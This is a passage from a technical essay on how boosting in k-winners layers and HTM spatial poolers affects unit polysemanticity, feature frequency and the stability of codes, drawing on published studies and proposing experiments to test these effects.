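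Splitting harms interpretability less than merging does. Each of the four units still responds only to the common feature, and may respond only to one recognisable variety of it. But the next layer needs input from all four units to detect the feature reliably. At a weight density of 40%, a unit in that layer has a 40% chance of being connected to any given one of the four, but only a 2.6% chance of being connected to all of them.

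Merging produces a polysemantic unit that represents ten features. When this unit wins, each feature is equally likely to be the reason, and the only way to tell which one is to look at the other nine winners.

### Fewer idle units, less sharing

The example assumes that a layer without boosting would give every feature its own unit, but such layers often leave many units idle. If half of the 100 units never win, the other 50 have to cover all 100 features, or two each on average. Bringing the idle units back into use would halve that average. In practice, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) cites a sparse autoencoder in which 64.7% of the 34 million features were dead.

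Boosting can also reduce the number of units that represent the same feature. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón, 2025) explains that Hebbian units without competition typically converge on the same dominant features. Allowing only one winner prevents this, but with ten winners, ten near-identical units can all win. If their shared feature appears in 40% of inputs, all ten have a duty cycle of 40%, and boosting lowers their values until other units win in place of some of them.

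The balance between these effects probably depends on the boost strength. Weak boosting may be enough to bring idle units into use. Once every unit is in use, stronger boosting only adds pressure to split and merge features.

### What weak boosting changes

The boost strengths of 1.0 and 1.5 in the 2019 networks are too low to make all units win equally often. With a target of 10% and β = 1.5, a unit that wins for 40% of inputs has its values multiplied by 0.64, so it still wins whenever its pre-activation is at least 1.57 times the cutoff. A unit that responds strongly to a common feature can therefore still win for nearly all inputs with that feature, and other units replace it only in borderline cases.

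A unit that wins for 1% of inputs gets a boost of just 1.14. That looks harmless, but all the extra wins come from inputs without the unit's feature. Suppose the pre-activations of the other units follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the cutoff for the top 10% at 1.28. One unit always wins when its own feature is present, in 1% of inputs. On all other inputs, its pre-activation follows a narrower bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5:

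| Boosting | The unit's duty cycle | Share of its wins without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 34% |
| β = 1 | 1.9% | 47% |
| β = 1.5 | 2.1% | 53% |
| Strong enough for equal use | 10% | 90% |

At β = 1.5, the unit still wins far less often than the target rate, but more than half of its wins now come from inputs without its feature. Weak boosting can therefore make a rare unit much less selective while barely evening out how often units win.

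These figures describe the unit before it has learnt from the extra wins, and training may reverse the effect. The boost factor for an underused unit can't exceed 1.16 here. If the extra wins raise the loss, gradient descent can cancel the boost by weakening the unit's response to those inputs by about 14%. Földiák's thresholds have no such limit, so they would eventually overcome any weakening.

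### The number of winners matters too

A unit may respond to several things simply because k is large. The activation density fixes how often the average unit wins, with or without boosting. Each of the ten digits in MNIST makes up about 10% of the images, and the ten spoken words are probably about equally common too. Dividing the activation density by 10% gives the number of classes that the average unit would cover if it won for every example of each:

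| Layer | Activation density in training | Classes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sparse MNIST network, hidden layer | 33.3% | 3.3 |
| Larger sparse MNIST network, hidden layer | 14.3% | 1.4 |
| Sparse speech network, last hidden layer | 10% | 1.0 |
| Super-sparse speech network, last hidden layer | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| Spatial pooler on MNIST | 2% | 0.2 |

In the smallest MNIST network, the average unit has to win for more than three digits' worth of images, and for five digits' worth once k rises by half after training. Such a unit can't detect only one digit, though it can still be monosemantic if it responds to a stroke that several digits share. Boosting pushes units towards this average win rate. Without it, some units could specialise in a single digit while others won for half the images.

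### What spatial pooler units learnt

Cui and colleagues describe merging in a spatial pooler they trained on images of 10 × 10 pixels, each containing a horizontal and a vertical bar five pixels long. After training, each unit responded to more than one bar, which they attribute to the need to reach the target of 2%.

The frequencies are consistent with this. If every bar lies fully inside the image, there are 60 possible horizontal bars and 60 vertical, so a given bar appears in about 1.7% of images, slightly less than the target. In a second set, each image contained one cross made of two such bars. A cross fits in only 36 places, so each appears in about 2.8% of images, and a unit could reach its target with one cross. Units trained on this set had cross-shaped receptive fields (the patterns of inputs they respond to).

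But the learning rule also affects how many bars a unit learns. When Cui and colleagues made connections with inactive inputs weaken by 0.05 instead of 0.02, most units responded to a single bar. They don't show the data, but the result makes sense. Under the original setting, each time a unit wins, a connection gains 0.1 if its input is active and loses 0.02 if not, so it grows on balance if its input is active in more than a sixth of the unit's wins. With a loss of 0.05, the required share rises to a third. A unit can therefore hold up to five equally common patterns that share no pixels under the first setting, but only two under the second. Since Cui and colleagues mention no change to boosting or to the 2% target, boosting can't be the whole explanation for the units with several bars.

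Cui and colleagues also showed a spatial pooler the 60,000 MNIST training images once. Some of the units they examined clearly detected single digits, while others responded to several. The 2% activation target can't explain why some units respond to several digits, because each digit makes up about 10% of the images, five times what a unit needs to reach the target. These units may be responding to strokes that the digits share. Cui and colleagues say that a set of units represents each input together, and that individual units are not meant to detect single instances.

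This is weak evidence about boosting in either direction, because Cui and colleagues inspected a random selection of units by eye, did not count how many were selective, and did not repeat the inspection without boosting.

### Equal use in models of images

Research on sparse coding makes a better case for using units equally. A sparse coding algorithm represents a small patch of an image as a sum of a few filters from a learnt set. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the same problem that occurs in k-winners layers, where filters that learn first tend to win again. SparseNet, a well-known sparse coding algorithm, counteracts this by adjusting the length of each filter, and the settings of this rule strongly affect whether learning converges.

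In *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations*, Perrinet (2007) derived a homeostatic rule that tunes the competition between units as they learn from patches of natural images. The choice of sparse coding algorithm made little difference to the results, but homeostasis made the code more efficient, and Perrinet concluded that competition works best when it is fair.

Perrinet measured the efficiency of the whole code, not how easy individual units are to interpret. Equal use of units also suits images unusually well, because edges vary continuously in position, angle and width. A layer can have many narrowly tuned units for common edges and a few broadly tuned units for rare ones, and each unit still responds to one kind of edge. This doesn't work for rare, unrelated features, because a unit can't cover several of them by being more broadly tuned.

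Units can also specialise without pressure towards equal use, as they did in the denoising autoencoders of *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. With enough noise in the training images, many units learnt to detect edges or small spots. The paper's derivation shows that two active units with similar weights pass on similar noise and their errors reinforce each other, so training favours units that respond to different features. The researchers suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity, but they did not test this.

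When they continued training with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that averages past gradients, many units eventually died, but this had no effect on the loss in training or on new data. A layer with more units than it needs may therefore gain little from using all of them.

The network in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is more similar to a k-winners layer. It has one hidden layer, selects the k strongest units and learns by backpropagation. To prevent dead units, Bricken and colleagues start training with all units active and gradually lower k to its final value, much as Makhzani and Frey had done. At first every unit learns, which brings its weights close to the data. As k falls, the units compete more, which forces each one to specialise in a part of the data.

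This schedule brings all units into use without forcing them to be used equally afterwards. Bricken and colleagues report that their design leads to more specialised, interpretable units. The schedule for k may not be the cause, though, because their design also differs from the Numenta layer in having no biases, no negative weights and a fixed length for each weight vector.

### Unequal features in language models

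The strongest evidence against giving all units the same target frequency comes from sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Ayonrinde counted how often each feature was active in published autoencoders that keep the k largest values. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf curve, where frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. For autoencoders trained on GPT-2, frequency was proportional to about 1/(rank + 6.8).

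That curve is very uneven. In an autoencoder with 24,576 features, the most active 1% would account for about 44% of all activations, and the least active half for under 9%. If all features were equally active, these shares would be 1% and 50%.

Ayonrinde considered equal use when designing Feature Choice, a new type of autoencoder. For each batch of text, every feature keeps its strongest responses, so no feature can be idle. In the simplest version, every feature keeps the same number of responses. Ayonrinde calls this natural if all features carry about the same amount of information, but chose numbers that follow the Zipf curve instead, so common features keep many responses per batch and rare ones keep few.

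The same curve helps identify features at risk of dying. Ayonrinde counts a feature as dying if it is in the least active quarter and is active less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. An extra loss term then trains dying features to reconstruct what the active features miss.

Boosting would count a unit with a rare feature as underused even when the unit is working well, because boosting compares every unit with the same target activation rate. It also helps a neglected unit by letting it replace a stronger one, often on an input that the stronger unit already represents. Ayonrinde's extra loss term instead trains a neglected feature on the part of the input that the model has not yet reconstructed, so the feature is more likely to learn something new.

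The Zipf curve describes features learnt by autoencoders, which may split or merge the language model's own features. The true frequencies could be more or less even than those in the curve. But this distribution came from training the autoencoders to reconstruct their input accurately with few active features. Such a steep curve would be surprising if using the features equally were the best way to do that.

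A k-winners layer could do the same by giving each unit its own target duty cycle. This would also make the layer more like the cortex, where each neuron returns to its own set point.

### How to test the effect directly

Neither Cui and colleagues nor Ahmad and Scheinkman compared what units respond to with and without boosting. Ahmad and Scheinkman measured accuracy but not selectivity. Evidence from other designs makes merging plausible but doesn't establish how much of it occurs in a boosted k-winners layer.

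A direct test would use artificial data in which researchers know every feature and its frequency, like the 100 features in the example above. They would train copies of a network with the same starting weights and mask but different boost strengths, from 0 through 1 and 1.5 to values high enough that all units win about equally often. To detect merging, they would measure how much more common each unit's main feature is among that unit's wins than in the whole dataset. The comparison is needed because a feature found in 40% of inputs will turn up in many of a unit's wins by chance. To detect splitting, they would count how many units it takes to cover most occurrences of each feature.

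Counting idle units would show how much recruitment has taken place. If recruitment is the main effect of weak boosting, units should become more selective as β rises from zero and the idle units disappear. If merging becomes the main effect at higher β, units for rare features should lose their selectivity first.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers could set β to zero after training and record the winners again. If the mixed units immediately become selective, the boosts were causing the extra wins. If they stay mixed, the weights have merged the features. Another option is to train a network without boosting that starts with a large k, as Bricken and colleagues did. If that network has no idle units either, any remaining difference between it and the boosted network must come from something other than recruiting idle units, most likely the pressure towards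 equal use.

The same measurements would need care on MNIST because a unit that responds to one curved stroke may win for several digits. A test that uses the digit labels as features would wrongly count that unit as polysemantic.

### When the winners for an input change

Boosting can also change which of the layer's units win for a given input over time. The next layer then receives a different signal for the same input, even if every unit is easy to interpret.

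Cui and colleagues defined a stability index to measure this. They periodically switch off learning and present the same sample of inputs. For M inputs, the index at test point j is

stability(j) = (1/M) Σᵢ |Aᵢ(j) ∩ Aᵢ(j − 1)| / |Aᵢ(j)|

where Aᵢ(j) is the set of winners for input i at that test point. The index is 1 if no winner has changed since the previous test point and 0 if all of them have. Between test points, the spatial pooler trains on the whole dataset. Their discussion of the results covers entropy and noise robustness but gives no value for stability.

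The index can miss slow drift because it compares only consecutive test points. If 2% of the winners change each time, it stays at 0.98. But if those changes are random and units rarely return, only about 36% of the original winners are left after 50 test points. Comparing each test point with the first one as well would reveal the drift.

In the 2021 conference paper *Improved HTM Spatial Pooler with Homeostatic Plasticity Control*, Dobric, Pech and colleagues found much larger changes. They used a spatial pooler with 2,048 units, about 40 of them active at a time. The inputs were numbers from 0 to 100, each encoded as a string of 200 bits with 15 ones. They presented the whole set repeatedly and measured, after each presentation, how many of a number's winners matched those from its previous presentation.

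The spatial pooler usually learnt a code for a number within two or three presentations. In one example, the code then stayed the same for about 200 cycles before it began to change. Over more than 25,000 cycles, the match repeatedly dropped from 100%, sometimes to zero, before the spatial pooler settled on a new code. The codes for different numbers changed at different times.

When Dobric and colleagues switched boosting off, the codes stayed the same for the whole run, but the number of winners varied widely across inputs. About 40 units represented 0, only four represented 6, and some numbers had no active units. Units in the spatial pooler need a minimum input to become active, which would explain how it can have too few winners.

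Their version of boosting probably made the instability worse than Numenta's current rule would. Their settings include a maximum boost of 10, which the exponential formula of Cui and colleagues doesn't have, so they appear to have used a rule like the older one, which Numenta replaced partly because its sudden steps caused instability. They also averaged duty cycles over 100 inputs, compared with the 1,000 that Cui and colleagues typically use. At an activation density of 2%, a unit at its target duty cycle wins only about twice in 100 inputs, so a single extra or missing win changes its duty cycle by half.

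The number of distinct inputs also affects how stable the codes are. In the forum thread *Question about TM stability, efficiency and boosting*, a user reported that a new boosting function had spread activity very evenly over 1,296 units, but that the same input now had dozens of different codes. A reply suggested using at least 1/s distinct inputs, where s is the activation density, or 13 inputs at a density of 8%. At that density, fixed codes for only five inputs could use at most 40% of the units, so boosting has to keep changing the codes to activate the rest. When the user returned to data with many more distinct inputs, the codes became almost completely stable after 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

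### Switching boosting off after a newborn stage

Dobric and colleagues wanted to keep the even activity that boosting produces while preventing the codes from changing. They drew on neuroscience research suggesting that, in the cortical layer that the spatial pooler models, this kind of regulation is active only early in an animal's development. They therefore had the spatial pooler use boosting only during an initial "newborn stage".

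A separate program, the controller, manages the change. It works as follows:

1. It leaves boosting on for a set number of cycles.
2. It then switches boosting off and compares each input's new code with the previous one.
3. It declares the spatial pooler stable when every input has kept the same number of winners and nearly the same code for a set number of cycles, usually between 15 and 150.

In the main example, the codes changed continuously during the newborn stage, which lasted about 300 cycles. They settled soon after it ended and stayed the same in tests of up to 30,000 cycles. The numbers of winners were also uniform. Dobric and colleagues report running the experiment more than 1,000 times with various settings and inputs, and say the spatial pooler always became stable eventually.

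When the newborn stage lasted only 25 cycles, not all units had come into regular use, and some codes changed again after the controller had marked the spatial pooler as stable. A longer stage prevented this, but the codes took longer to become usable.

Boosting may not have been the only cause of the instability. In *On the Importance of the Newborn Stage When Learning Patterns*, Dobric, Pech and colleagues (2022) switched off two mechanisms after the newborn stage: boosting, and a second one that strengthens the connections of slightly underactive units. The codes then stayed stable for the life of the spatial pooler. The second mechanism resembles bumping, which the k-winners layer did not inherit, so that layer has one fewer possible source of instability.

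### Does the problem carry over to backpropagation?

Unlike the spatial pooler in these experiments, which never stopped learning, a k-winners network keeps its weights and duty cycles fixed after training. The same input therefore always has the same winners, so the trained network can't lose its codes the way the spatial pooler did.

Codes can still change during training, but boosting probably causes little of that change at the strengths used in 2019. In the speech network's last hidden layer, chance fluctuations in the duty cycles shift a unit's boost by about 1% at β = 1.5. If the layer's 1,000 pre-activations follow a bell curve, random shifts of this size replace about one of the 100 winners. Changes in the weights probably replace many more. The next layer is trained at the same time, so it can adapt to gradual changes in the codes, whereas a stored sequence in Numenta's HTM system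 depends on codes that stay the same.

Numenta's option to reduce β after each epoch works like a gradual end to the newborn stage. This is safer than switching boosting off after training. The next layer is trained on winners chosen by boosted values, so a sudden change would give it codes that did not occur in training. If β falls during training, the weights can adjust to the change.

Reducing β might also undo some of the merging. Once the boost is gone, a unit that represents a rare feature no longer wins for inputs it matches only weakly, so it then trains mainly on that feature. But if the unit already responds strongly to several unrelated features, it will keep winning for all of them without the boost. Running the test described above with constant and decreasing boost strengths could settle this.

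Ahmad and Scheinkman did not measure whether the same units kept winning during training. Anyone with their code could measure this by saving the network after each epoch and applying the stability index to a fixed set of images. They should also test a network without boosting for comparison, because the codes change somewhat whenever the weights do.

If boosting stays on while a network learns new tasks, it could reassign units from the old task to the new one, as it did when the spatial pooler forgot its old inputs. Weak boosting would reassign fewer units, but each of them would still lose part of what it had learnt.

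Bricken and colleagues avoided this by recruiting their units before the tasks began, lowering k while they trained the network on a large general collection of images. The network then learnt the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, with 2,000 epochs for each pair and no return to earlier pairs. With 10,000 hidden units and k = 10, it classified 71% of the images from all ten classes correctly at the end. An ordinary ReLU network of the same size reached 21%, and a network trained on all the classes together reached 93%. Only a few units win for each input, so learning a new pair of classes changes a small part of the network. Bricken and colleagues found that every component of their design was necessary for this result, so adding a large starting k to a Numenta layer might not be enough to reproduce it.
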